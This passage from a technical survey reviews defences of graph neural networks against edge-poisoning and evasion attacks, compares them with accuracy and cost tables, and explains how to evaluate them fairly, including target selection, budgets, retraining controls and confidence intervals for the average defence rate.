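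Tests of KCES used poisoning attacks from Nettack, Metattack, Min-Max (which alternates PGD steps with retraining), DICE (which deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them) and random edits. On Cora, with 25% of the edges changed by Metattack, KCES raised the GCN's accuracy from 53.1% to 83.0%, close to the 84.0% KCES reached on the clean graph. Jaccard filtering reached 75.3% and Pro-GNN 63.4%. On Polblogs, under the same attack, KCES scored 82.7%, compared with 63.1% for the GCN. On OGB-arXiv, PR-BCD reduced the accuracy of KCES from 69.3% to 58.6%.

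The results on Flickr, a graph of images, are harder to interpret. After Metattack, KCES scored 76.6% and the GCN 36.9%, but the GCN scored only 56.2% on the clean graph, and random edits raised that to 62.8%. The original edges apparently lower the GCN's accuracy, so a method can do well on Flickr just by deleting many of them. Jia and colleagues use the validation nodes to choose what fraction of edges to delete, between 10% and 90%.

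They also measured the cost of most of these defences on PubMed. The times include preprocessing and 200 rounds of training.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Memory (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, no defence | 2.3 | 1,484 |
| Jaccard filtering | 3.5 | 1,490 |
| KCES | 6.4 | 1,539 |
| GCN-SVD | 6.6 | 6,266 |
| RGCN | 9.6 | 8,950 |
| GNNGuard | 415 | 9,689 |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 | 17,518 |

Pro-GNN took about two hours and ran out of memory on OGB-arXiv. GNNGuard's running time is surprising, because Zhang and Zitnik calculate that it should be of the same order as the GCN's. The implementation may be the cause.

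### GJDNet: separate subspaces and spherical classes

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed *GJDNet* to work on heterophilous graphs as well. It projects the features into several subspaces (three in the experiments) and combines neighbours separately in each, so an adversarial neighbour may distort one subspace without affecting the others.

Within each subspace, the network computes the cosine similarity between a node and each of its neighbours. It uses the median similarity as a reference if a few very low values pull the mean down, and the mean otherwise. It then drops every neighbour whose similarity is more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above or below this reference. (The printed formula uses the mean in both cases, but a figure caption gives the rule described here.) The filter is off for nodes with few neighbours. On Cora, the best setting turned it off below degree 7, and the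 mean degree is about 4, so the filter probably skips most nodes.

GJDNet also changes the final classification. Training pulls the nodes of each class towards a common centre and pushes the centres apart. Each class is then given a sphere around its centre, with a radius equal to the distance to its farthest training node, and the network can reject a node that lies outside every sphere. After a Min-Max attack on 5% of the edges, it rejected between 46% and 78% of the perturbed nodes, depending on the graph. Without the rejection rate for unperturbed nodes, it's hard to tell how much more often the network rejects perturbed ones.

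Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet against Min-Max, Nettack and random edits. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after Min-Max changed 25% of the edges. Texas and Cornell are small heterophilous graphs of university web pages.

| Graph | GCN | Loss | GJDNet | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 9.4 | 85.6 → 77.7 | 7.9 |
| PubMed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 23.4 | 88.2 → 68.0 | 20.2 |
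| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 4.9 | 66.7 → 60.5 | 6.2 |
| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 4.1 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 8.6 |

GJDNet was more accurate than the GCN on all eight graphs in the study, but it lost more points under attack than the GCN did on five of them, including all four heterophilous ones. On those five graphs, GJDNet was already more accurate before the attack, and the results don't show that it resists the attack better.

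### RGDM: adding clean nodes

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves every hostile edge in place and adds new nodes that have known classes and are linked to existing nodes. The new nodes give the classifier more labelled examples and some additional clean edges.

RGDM generates new nodes with two networks. An autoencoder first learns to compress each node and its edges into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them from it. During training, it also learns to leave out suspicious edges, and a penalty on small singular values keeps the compressed representation close to low rank. A diffusion model then learns to generate new lists for a given class by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The autoencoder turns each new list into a node with features and edges. The defender adds these nodes to the attacked graph and trains any classifier on the result.

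Part of the effect is dilution. On Citeseer, RGDM adds 785 edges, which lowers the attacker's edits from 25% to about 20.6% of the edge count.

Wang and colleagues tested RGDM against Metattack, Nettack and a topology attack, with a plain GCN and with two robust classifiers, Pro-GNN and SG-GSR. The table gives percentage accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges.

| Graph | GCN | GCN with RGDM | SG-GSR | SG-GSR with RGDM |
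| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 47.5 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 79.1 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 56.5 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| PubMed | 75.5 | 81.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 |

The gains for the GCN look large, but its accuracy on all three citation graphs is still slightly below what Jin and colleagues measured without any edges. The comparison seems fair, since the two papers give the same accuracies for the undefended GCN. The gains for SG-GSR are smaller but more convincing, because SG-GSR is already well above the accuracy measured without edges. On PubMed, though, RGDM helped SG-GSR more on the clean graph (2.6 points) than under attack (1.4 points), so not all of the gain comes from robustness.

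Against Nettack with five edits per target, RGDM raised the GCN's accuracy from 55.5% to 59.4% on Cora and from 47.6% to 55.7% on Citeseer. Under Metattack on the heterophilous graph Chameleon, it raised the accuracy of a classifier designed for such graphs by about 2.4 points. Generating the nodes is slow. Training the autoencoder alone took 153 minutes on PubMed and 452 minutes on OGB-arXiv.

### When the assumptions fail

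Similarity rules need informative features. Polblogs has no node features, so each node is usually given a unique identifier instead. No two nodes then share a feature, and every pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0. The filter would delete every edge and leave the GCN with no information for classifying the nodes.

Defences that filter edges by similarity also need homophily. Cui and colleagues found that attacks tend to reverse a graph's normal pattern of connections, so in heterophilous graphs the edges an attacker adds often join similar nodes. A similarity filter then keeps the attacker's edges and deletes genuine ones, and on Chameleon GNNGuard can delete every edge.

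Their results for Jaccard filtering are consistent with this. The filter helps the GCN on clean heterophilous graphs because most of a node's neighbours there are misleading. It raised accuracy by 8.6 points on Texas and 9.3 on Cornell. After Min-Max had changed 25% of the edges, the gains fell to 3.3 and 4.8 points, as one would expect if many of the added edges passed the filter.

Low-rank methods fail when the hostile edges form a strong pattern of their own. In the example with two groups of ten, suppose the attacker adds 25 edges, connecting each of five nodes in one group to each of five in the other. Keeping the two largest singular values then leaves each hostile edge with a weight of 0.72, compared with 0.19 when there was only one. A targeted attacker with a small budget can't build such a block, but may be able to use one that already exists. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out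 that the strongest patterns in real graphs are often concentrated on a few nodes, and that edges fitting these patterns mostly survive the approximation.

This may explain GCN-SVD's results on Polblogs, where Jin and colleagues tested it against Metattack. With 5% of the edges changed, GCN-SVD scored 89.1% and the undefended GCN scored 73.1%. With 25% changed, the defence no longer helped, scoring 48.7% compared with 49.2% for the undefended GCN.

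## Choosing the target nodes, budget and baseline

An evaluator scores a defence by comparing the attack success rate on the defended classifier with the rate on the undefended baseline. The comparison is fair only if the defence is the sole difference between the two tests, so both must use the same labelled nodes, tuning effort, kinds of targets, budget and attack. Some of these conditions can change a success rate by 10 percentage points or more.

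### The test, step by step

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues provides a good template. For each graph and classifier, it works as follows:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times, and use the same five splits for every classifier.
2. On each split, train the classifier with many combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Keep the combination with the best accuracy on the clean validation nodes.
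3. Train the classifier with these settings three times, from different random starting weights.
4. After each run, pick 50 test nodes that the classifier gets right.
5. Attack each of these targets separately, always starting from the clean graph.
6. For an evasion attack, run the trained classifier on the altered graph. For a poisoning attack, train it again on the altered graph, with the same settings, and then check the target.
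7. Divide the number of misclassified targets by the number of attempts.

Five splits, three runs and 50 targets give 750 attempts for each attack and budget. Step 7 of the printed pseudocode wrongly counts a target as a success when the classifier still classifies it correctly. Following the pseudocode as printed would turn a success rate of 28% into 72%.

The splits need to be the same because the choice of labelled nodes affects robustness. *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) compares random training nodes with two deliberate selections of the same size. One takes the nodes with the highest degree in each class. The other adds nodes one at a time, choosing those whose neighbours have the fewest links to the training set so far, so that most of the remaining nodes end up next to a labelled one. With these selections,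 the attacker often needed two to four times as many edits to reach the same probability of success as with random training nodes. Labelling more random nodes, up to 30% of the graph, did not reliably give the same protection.

### Tuning both classifiers

Ngo and colleagues used nearly four fifths of their 453,461 training runs for tuning. To measure the effect of tuning, they also attacked undefended classifiers with fixed settings. The largest effects were on GIN, a graph neural network that combines neighbours differently from a GCN. In poisoning attacks on Cora and Citeseer, SGA's success rate against GIN was 15.3 points higher on average when GIN was tuned. On PubMed the difference was 6.3 points. The average absolute change across all attacks and classifiers was 5.2 points.

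Tuning can also make a classifier look more robust. With a budget of five edges on PubMed, tuning lowered Nettack's success rate against GraphSAGE by 18.5 points. For the GCN on Cora, tuning changed Nettack's evasion results by at most 3.1 points but raised PGD's by 11 to 15 points at budgets of two edges or more. Ngo and colleagues also tuned the surrogates, so a stronger attack may explain some of that increase.

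An evaluator who tunes a new defence carefully but leaves the baseline at its default settings is therefore partly measuring the effect of tuning. Even the benchmark's tuning covered 2,187 combinations of settings for the GCN and 4,374 for GRAND, but only 48 for GNNGuard and 6 for Jaccard filtering. The models' starting weights also differ because each uses its usual initialisation scheme, which Ngo and colleagues acknowledge can affect robustness. The simplest remedy is to tune both classifiers over the same values for every setting they share, and to initialise them in the same way where possible.

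Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that many defences did poorly with their published settings, so they instead looked for settings that improved robustness to their attacks without changing clean accuracy. They did the same for the undefended GCN. This gives each defence its best chance, whereas tuning on clean data is closer to what an operator could do without knowing the attack. Either rule is reasonable if it applies to both the defended and undefended classifiers.

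### Which nodes to attack

Most earlier tests follow Nettack's usual selection of 40 correctly classified nodes, which takes account of the classification margin but not the degree. Ngo and colleagues added two groups chosen by degree:

| Group | Nettack's usual selection | 2026 benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest margin | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest margin | 10 | 10 |
| Random | 20 | 10 |
| Highest degree | – | 10 |
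| Lowest degree | – | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 50 |

Including high-degree nodes among the targets makes a big difference to the measured attack success. In poisoning attacks on the homophilous graphs, undefended classifiers misclassified high-degree nodes at average rates of only 0.05 to 0.28. In evasion attacks, the misclassification rate falls as degree rises, as the next table shows with percentages averaged over four undefended classifiers and three attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD).

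| Degree | Cora | Citeseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

On Cora, the rate goes back up to 47% at degree 12, but with a standard deviation of 41 points.

Including degree in the selection lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and Citeseer and 15 on PubMed. The largest drop was 26.9 points, for PGD with three edges against the GCN on PubMed. The new low-degree targets are easy to attack, but not easy enough to offset the difficulty of the new high-degree ones.

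The same defence can score differently on different mixes of targets. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of low-degree targets and 20% of high-degree ones, and a defence cuts the low-degree rate to 40% but doesn't change the high-degree rate. On low-degree targets only, the defence prevents half of the successful attacks. On an equal mix, the overall success rate falls from 50% to 30%, so the defence prevents only 40% of them.

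Neither selection represents the whole graph. The ten nodes with the highest degree are a fifth of the benchmark's targets but less than 0.4% of the nodes in Cora. Many of the same high-degree nodes will also appear in several splits, so 150 attempts on them involve far fewer than 150 different nodes. An evaluator should report each group separately and use the random group to estimate the risk to an ordinary node. The random group has only ten targets per run, so it would be worth adding more.

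Mujkanovic and colleagues ignored the margin and drew 20 targets from each of six degree groups (1, 2, 3, 5, 8–10 and 15–25), or 120 per split. This is better for studying degree, but less informative about nodes that the classifier only just gets right. The evaluator should use the same targets for both classifiers, however they are selected. Step 4 of the benchmark picks the targets again for each classifier, so the baseline and the defended model are tested on partly different nodes, which makes the score harder to interpret.

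### Fixed and proportional budgets

Ngo and colleagues gave the attacker between one and five edges for every target. Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget relative to the target's degree, up to 200%. For a node with ten neighbours, a budget of 70% allows seven edits. The 2018 Nettack experiments used the degree plus two. These rules differ most at the extremes:

| Degree of the target | One edge, as a share of degree | Five edges, as a share of degree | Edits allowed at 100% of degree | Edits allowed at degree plus two |
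| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 500% | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 25% | 125% | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 5% | 25% | 20 | 22 |

A fixed budget makes sense if each edit is about equally difficult or risky for the attacker, for example because any new connection might be detected. It shows which nodes are easy to attack. But a high-degree node may survive one edit simply because it has many other neighbours, so its survival is weak evidence that the defence works.

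A proportional budget largely removes this advantage, because the number of edits needed to flip a node's predicted class is usually proportional to its degree. However, it lets the attacker make 20 edits around one node and only one around another, which may not be realistic. Proportional budgets also need a rounding rule, because at 50% a node with one neighbour could get either no edits or one.

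A budget that is too large can hide a defence's effect. When the undefended classifier fails on nearly every target, as it did with Nettack's budget in 2018, many targets may have received far more edits than they needed. A defence that doubles the number of edits needed could then appear useless. If the budget is too small, there are few successful attacks to prevent. Chen and colleagues dropped RL-S2V from their defence tests because, with one edge, it succeeded on only 9.17% of targets.

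The best solution is to test a range of budgets. With a greedy attack such as Nettack this takes little extra work, because the first two edits of a five-edit attack are the same as the two-edit attack. The evaluator can plot the share of targets still classified correctly at each budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues summarise this curve by the area under it, so that the result doesn't depend on a single budget. Miller and colleagues instead report how many edits the attacker needs for a given probability of success, which is easier to interpret when the money or effort each edit takes is known.

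### Why the baseline must come from the same test

With one edge per target, FGA succeeded on 66.27% of targets in Chen and colleagues' 2019 tests. In the 2026 benchmark, it succeeded on 27.87% against the GCN on Cora. An evaluator who took the first figure as the undefended rate and the second as the defended rate would credit the defence with preventing 58% of successful attacks, although neither test included a defence.

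The two figures come from quite different conditions:

| Condition | 2019 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphs | average of Polblogs, Cora and Citeseer | Cora only |
| Classifier | two-layer GCN | GCN with two to four layers, chosen by tuning |
| Targets | correctly classified nodes, with no stated selection by degree | five groups of ten |
| Tuning | no stated procedure | on clean validation nodes |
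| Repetition | no stated number of splits or runs | five splits, three runs each |

This is not a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much each condition contributed, but Ngo and colleagues tested two of the conditions separately. Without the groups chosen by degree, FGA's success rate on Cora would have been 39.7%, so those groups account for about 12 points of the 38-point gap. With fixed settings instead of tuned ones, the rate would have been 27.2%, so tuning made almost no difference in this case. Most of the gap remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues give only the average over their three graphs, so their rate on Cora alone may have been higher or lower.

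### A control with no edits

In a poisoning test, the classifier trains once before the attack and once after. The second run can start from different random weights, so it may misclassify some targets even if the graph is unchanged. The test then counts these errors as successful attacks.

This problem is worst for targets with a low margin. The evaluator picks them because one training run only just classified them correctly, so another run may well misclassify them. If half of the ten low-margin targets flip on retraining, they add 10 points to the success rate before the attacker makes any edits.

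In the benchmark's results for RUNG on Squirrel, FGA with a budget of one edge succeeded on 1.87% of targets in the evasion test and on 20.53% after retraining on the edited graph. The other six attacks also succeeded more often after retraining, with Nettack's rate rising from 0.27% to 6.53%. The increase could come from the edits, which affect what RUNG learns, or from the retraining itself. The benchmark's procedure doesn't include retraining on the unedited graph, so it can't separate the two.

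The results give a rough upper limit on how many targets retraining alone flips. That number should be about the same for every attack, and the lowest rate after retraining was 6.27%, for GOttack. If the edits rarely help the classifier, retraining alone probably explains no more than about 6 of FGA's 20.53 points. But the standard deviations are between 4 and 10 points, so this estimate can't replace a direct measurement.

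The control is easy to run:

1. Retrain each classifier on the clean graph, using the same settings and random seeds as in the poisoning test.
2. Count how many of the targets it now gets wrong.
3. Report this rate next to the attack success rate.

If 6% of targets flip without any edits and 20% flip after the attack, the attack accounts for a net increase of about 14 percentage points. The defended classifier needs its own control without edits, because some defences make training more stable and others less.

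Fixing one seed for all training runs would remove much of this noise but can introduce a different error. When Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked Pro-GNN, some of their edits worked only if training used the same seed as the attack. A real attacker usually can't know the seed, so the evaluator should retrain with several seeds and average the results.

### Which edits a real attacker could make

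Most tests let the attacker add or delete any edge at the target, but few real attackers have that much freedom. Zügner and colleagues restrict the attacker to a set of controlled nodes, $\mathcal{A}$, and require every edited edge to touch at least one of them:

$$A'_{uv} \neq A_{uv} \;\Rightarrow\; u \in \mathcal{A} \text{ or } v \in \mathcal{A}$$

Mujkanovic and colleagues leave out Nettack's degree test because it concerns only one property of the whole graph, has no clear connection to the classes of individual nodes, and barely weakens attacks in practice. The test also doesn't establish whether the attacker could make a given edit.

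Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, start from what an intruder in a company network can do. The nodes of their graph are endpoints (an address and a port) and the edges are network flows, which are records of traffic between two endpoints. The intruder has taken over one or more machines inside the network. They don't have the training data, can't see the detector's predictions, and can't change the recorded graph directly. They have three options:

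- send harmless traffic from a compromised machine to random other machines
- send malicious traffic to random machines
- bring new endpoints into the graph

All three add something to the graph, and none can delete a flow the network has already recorded. The attacks are evasion attacks because the intruder acts after training.

Galli and colleagues defend the detector with a form of adversarial training. They train it on clean traffic for 100 rounds, then for another 100 while adding copies of harmless flows whose endpoints they have replaced with low-degree nodes. These copies imitate the harmless traffic an intruder might add, and making them doesn't require running an attack.

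Harmless extra traffic was generally the most damaging attack. The defence worked best on a botnet called Menti, where adversarial training raised the average detection rate under this attack from 0.027 to 0.926. Both detectors found all of Menti's malicious flows when there was no attack. Malicious extra traffic often became easier to detect as the intruder sent more of it, because it formed recognisable patterns. Adding new endpoints had an effect only when there were more than 100.

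These figures aren't comparable with the success rates for GCNs. The detector, E-GraphSAGE, classifies edges (network flows), not nodes, and the intruder picks the other machines at random instead of looking for the most harmful connection. A defence that copes with random additions could still fail against carefully chosen ones.

The restrictions carry over easily to node classification. An evaluator can list the nodes the attacker controls and the edits the attacker could make, then remove all other node pairs from the attack's candidates. This is a small change, because FGA and Nettack already discard impossible edits. The baseline needs the same restrictions, because an attacker who can only add edges may have a much lower success rate even without a defence.

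## Calculating the reduction in attack success

Once the evaluator has attacked both classifiers under the same conditions, the score takes only two short calculations. Chen and colleagues start with the attack success rate (ASR), measured on test nodes that the GCN classified correctly before the attack:

$$\operatorname{ASR} = \frac{\text{target nodes misclassified after the attack}}{\text{all target nodes}}$$

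The average defence rate (ADR) compares the rate for the undefended baseline, $\operatorname{ASR}_0$, with the rate for the defended classifier, $\operatorname{ASR}_D$:

$$\operatorname{ADR} = \frac{\operatorname{ASR}_0 - \operatorname{ASR}_D}{\operatorname{ASR}_0} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{ASR}_D}{\operatorname{ASR}_0}$$

Suppose an attack on 200 targets succeeds 120 times without the defence and 84 times with it. The success rates are 60% and 42%, so the ADR is (60 − 42)/60, or 30%.

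An ADR of 100% means that no attack succeeds against the defended classifier, 0 means that attacks succeed as often as they do without the defence, and a negative ADR means that they succeed more often. The highest possible score is always 100%, but the lowest is $1 - 1/\operatorname{ASR}_0$, which is −67% for a baseline attack success rate of 60% and −900% for a baseline of 10%.

Scores can be slightly negative. Against FGA, random edge dropping scored 0.00% on Polblogs, −0.52% on Cora and −2.90% on Citeseer. With FGA's average baseline success rate of 66.27%, a score of −2.90% would raise the success rate to about 68.2%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

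### A survey that reverses the sign

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph*, print a different formula:

$$\operatorname{ADR} = \frac{\operatorname{ASR}_D}{\operatorname{ASR}_0} - 1$$

They add that a higher value means a better defence. But their formula is the 2019 formula with its sign reversed, so every defence that works gets a negative score. The table shows both versions for a baseline of 120 successful attacks out of 200.

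| Successes with the defence | 2019 formula | Survey's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | −100% |
| 84 | 30% | −30% |
| 120 | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | −25% | 25% |

Anyone who used the survey's formula and picked the highest score would choose the worst defence.

The scores from 2019 can't have come from the survey's formula. Target-AT scored at least 62% against FGA on all three graphs. Without a defence, FGA's success rate averaged 66.27%, so it was at least that high on one of them. Under the survey's formula, FGA's success rate on that graph with the defence would be at least 1.62 times its rate without it, or more than 107%.

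The survey also calculates both rates on the nodes that the attack could in theory affect, rather than on those that were classified correctly beforehand. A later version of another survey, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018), describes the ADR but gives no formula. Since the literature is inconsistent, a paper that reports an ADR should include the formula used.

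### Confidence intervals

A different sample of 200 targets would have given a somewhat different score. The log-ratio method gives an approximate range for the true value. It works with the ratio $R = \operatorname{ASR}_D / \operatorname{ASR}_0$, which is 0.7 in the example, and takes its logarithm because the errors are more symmetric on that scale. With $x_0$ successes among $n_0$ targets without the defence, and $x_D$ among $n_D$ with it, the standard error of $\ln R$ is

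$$\operatorname{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_D} - \frac{1}{n_D} + \frac{1}{x_0} - \frac{1}{n_0}}$$

For the example:

1. The standard error is $\sqrt{1/84 - 1/200 + 1/120 - 1/200} \approx 0.101$.
2. The 95% interval for $\ln R$ is $\ln 0.7 \pm 1.96 \cdot 0.101$, or about −0.555 to −0.158.
3. Exponentiating gives a range for $R$ of 0.574 to 0.854.
4. Subtracting from 1 gives an ADR between 15% and 43%.

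With 40 targets, the number in Nettack's usual selection, the interval is much wider. If the attack succeeds 24 times without the defence and 17 times with it, the ADR is 29% and the interval runs from about −10% to 54%. A test of this size, analysed this way, can't distinguish a defence that prevents half of the successful attacks from one that prevents none. Halving the interval's width requires roughly four times as many targets.

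Chen and colleagues report their ADRs to two decimal places, with no measure of uncertainty. *GraphAttacker* (2021) is better in this respect because it gives 95% confidence intervals for its attack success rates on link prediction, the task of predicting missing edges.

Ngo and colleagues report standard deviations, but apparently in two different units. For L1D-RND on Cora, they give 13.20 ± 0.04 for the GCN and 6.27 ± 4.13 for GNNGuard. Each run has 50 targets, so one target accounts for 2 percentage points, and a spread of 0.04 points between runs is impossible. The GCN's 0.04 must be a fraction, equal to 4 percentage points. Reading it as 0.04 points would make the baseline seem a hundred times more precise than it is.

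Leaving out runs also makes results look more precise. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *Power up! Robust Graph Convolutional Network via Graph Powering* that accuracy on the citation graphs was extremely sensitive to the starting weights. They reported clean accuracy for only the best 50 of 100 runs, ranked by validation accuracy. An interval based on those runs would not show the range of accuracy to expect from an ordinary run.

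### Using the fact that each node is tested twice

The log-ratio method treats the two tests as if they used unrelated nodes. If the evaluator attacks the same 200 nodes both times, the results are linked, because a fragile node is likely to fail in both tests. The two totals could, for example, break down like this:

| | Attack succeeds with the defence | Attack fails with the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
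| **Attack succeeds without the defence** | 78 | 42 |
| **Attack fails without the defence** | 6 | 74 |

The defence prevents 42 successes and causes 6 new ones, a net reduction of 36 out of 120. If the two tests were unrelated, we would expect it to prevent about 70 and cause about 34. The net reduction would be the same, but many more nodes would change in both directions, so chance would affect the difference more.

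A paired bootstrap takes the link into account:

1. Record both outcomes for every target.
2. Draw 200 targets at random, with replacement, and keep the two outcomes of each target together.
3. Calculate the ADR for this sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The result should be close to that of a paired version of the log-ratio method, whose standard error is

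$$\operatorname{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{42 + 6}{120 \cdot 84}} \approx 0.069$$

This gives an interval from 20% to 39%, compared with 15% to 43% before.

Pairing can change the conclusion of a small test. Suppose the defence prevents 8 successes and causes 1 in the test with 40 targets. The paired formula gives an interval from about 5% to 47%, which no longer includes zero. The formula is only approximate with so few changes, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the defence had no effect, each of the nine changes would be equally likely to be a prevented success or a caused one, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur only about 4% of the time.

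Many evaluations attack the same node in several runs. The bootstrap should resample nodes and keep each node's results together, because otherwise it treats repeated tests of one node as independent evidence. This still leaves out the variation between training splits. Five splits are too few to estimate that variation well, so it's best to report the score for each split too.

### Small baselines

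The ADR divides by the undefended success rate, so it is unstable when that rate is low. RL-S2V's rate of 9.17% in 2019 is about 18 successes on 200 targets. If a defence reduced these to 13, the ADR would be 28%, but the unpaired interval would run from −43% to 64%. Measuring a 30% reduction as precisely as in the first example would take about 2,400 targets. Chen and colleagues were right to leave RL-S2V out of their defence tests.

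A large relative reduction can also be a small absolute one. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) tested a defence for groups of drones. The attacker's intended assignment was carried out in 6.6% of time slots without the defence and in 0.1% with it. The reduction is 98.5% by the ADR formula, but only 6.5 percentage points in absolute terms.

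The same study also subtracts the rate at which a random schedule would match the attacker's plan (0.0125%) from both figures. That barely matters here, and the reduction becomes 98.7%. In a poisoning test on a graph, the equivalent correction can matter a lot, because retraining can change some predictions without any edits. If $c_0$ and $c_D$ are the shares of targets that change in the control without edits, the corrected score is

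$$\operatorname{ADR}_{\text{net}} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{ASR}_D - c_D}{\operatorname{ASR}_0 - c_0}$$

Suppose the success rate is 20% without the defence and 13% with it, and 6% of the targets change in both controls. The ordinary ADR is 35%, and the net ADR is 50%. The correction lowers the baseline from 20% to 14%, so the net ADR requires more targets for the same precision.

### Averaging over attacks, graphs and runs

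Suppose two attacks are each tested on 100 targets:

| Attack | Successes without the defence | Successes with it | ADR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Both together | 90 | 49 | 46% |

The mean of the two ADRs is 30%, while the pooled counts give 46%. The pooled score is the share of all successful attacks that the defence prevents. The mean weights both attacks equally, even though the second attack's score depends on a single node.

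The averages in the 2019 paper are unweighted means. On Cora, for example, Target-AT had an ADR of 76.26% against FGA and 12.87% against Nettack, and Chen and colleagues give the average as 44.57%. They don't report the undefended success rates for Cora alone. If the undefended rates averaged over the three graphs applied to Cora, the defence would reduce FGA's success rate from 66.3% to 15.7% and Nettack's from 49.2% to 42.9%, and the pooled ADR would be 49%.

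Neither average accounts for an attacker who can choose between the two methods. Without the defence, this attacker would use FGA and succeed 66.3% of the time. With it, they would switch to Nettack and succeed 42.9% of the time, so the reduction is only 35%. This is probably the most relevant of the three figures for a defender who faces a competent attacker.

For each attack, *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) reports the mean accuracy over ten defences, the mean of the three highest accuracies, and a weighted accuracy. A similar summary for a defence could average over the three attacks most effective against it.

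The same problem comes up when averaging over runs. Nettack had 14 successes on Squirrel across 15 runs, so at least one run had none, and calculating the ADR for that run would mean dividing by zero. Adding up the successes from all runs before dividing avoids this.

### Which nodes to count

The two classifiers usually get different nodes right before the attack. Chen and colleagues count the nodes "classified correctly before attacked" but don't specify by which classifier. There are three reasonable choices:

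- **Separate sets:** each classifier is tested on nodes that it classifies correctly itself.
- **A shared set:** both are tested on nodes that they both classify correctly.
- **A fixed set:** both are tested on the same nodes, including any that they get wrong before the attack.

The choice can even change the sign of the score. Take 200 nodes, of which the undefended classifier gets 160 right. The defended one gets only 120 of these right, and no others. The 40 nodes it loses are fragile, and the attack flips 36 of them on the undefended classifier. On the 120 shared nodes, the attack succeeds 60 times against each classifier. If the attack never corrects a wrong prediction, the results are as follows:

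| Node set | Wrong after the attack, undefended | Wrong after the attack, defended | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 96 of 160 (60%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 17% |
| Shared | 60 of 120 (50%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 0% |
| Fixed | 136 of 200 (68%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | −3% |

This defence prevents no attacks on the shared nodes. It still scores 17% with separate sets of nodes, because it misclassifies the most fragile nodes before the attack, which excludes them from its test.

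The 2026 benchmark uses separate sets, so an ADR calculated from its results can contain this error. Wu and colleagues selected 40 nodes and compared accuracy on them with and without Jaccard filtering, which is closer to using a fixed set. The shared set is best for an ADR because both classifiers label all its nodes correctly before the attack, so any change is due to the attack. But it leaves out the nodes that only one classifier gets right, so the evaluator should also report clean accuracy. A fixed set combines errors from before and after the attack, so the result is useful for estimating the total number of errors but is not an ADR.

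### Percentages and percentage points

A fall in attack success from 60% to 42% is a reduction of 18 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms. The two are easy to confuse. Ngo and colleagues write that Nettack's average success rate rose from 27.76% for evasion to 32.48% for poisoning, and call this a "4.72% relative increase". It's an increase of 4.72 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms.

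They also give an improvement of 8.9% for L1D-RND, but not the two success rates behind it. L1D-RND's success rate on the GCN rose by only 0.7 points on average over the three homophilous graphs, so the 8.9% is probably a relative change. If so, the two figures are in different units. Reporting both success rates with any change would remove the ambiguity.

Medicine uses the same two measures. The relative risk reduction uses the ADR formula with the risk of illness in place of the attack success rate, as does vaccine efficacy. The absolute risk reduction is the difference, in percentage points, between the risks with and without treatment. Its inverse is the number needed to treat, the number of people who must be treated to prevent one case.

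The number needed to treat is useful for defences too. At a baseline attack success rate of 60%, an ADR of 30% prevents one successful attack for every 5.6 targets attacked. At a baseline of 2%, the same ADR prevents one for every 167. Unlike a patient in most medical trials, a node can be tested both with and without the defence, which makes the paired interval possible.

### Other single-number measures

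Some measures have similar names to the ADR but are calculated differently. *CARE* (2024), a framework for testing security software, uses the defence success rate, which is the share of attacks that fail. In the example with 200 targets, this is 58% with the defence. But 40% of attacks already fail without it, so readers can't tell how much a defence helps unless the baseline is reported too.

*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), a study of image classifiers, uses the defence rate, which is the share of successfully attacked images that the defence corrects. In the paired example, the defence corrects 42 of 120 successfully attacked nodes, so the defence rate is 35%. The ADR is 30% because it also subtracts the six attacks that succeed only when the defence is used.

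**Average confidence difference.** Chen and colleagues report this next to the ADR. For each node $i$ in the set $N_s$ of correctly classified targets, they take the classification margin in probabilities, with its sign reversed ($\operatorname{CD}_i$), and average how much the attack changes it:

$$\operatorname{ACD} = \frac{1}{|N_s|}\sum_{i \in N_s}\left(\operatorname{CD}_i(A'_i) - \operatorname{CD}_i(A)\right)$$

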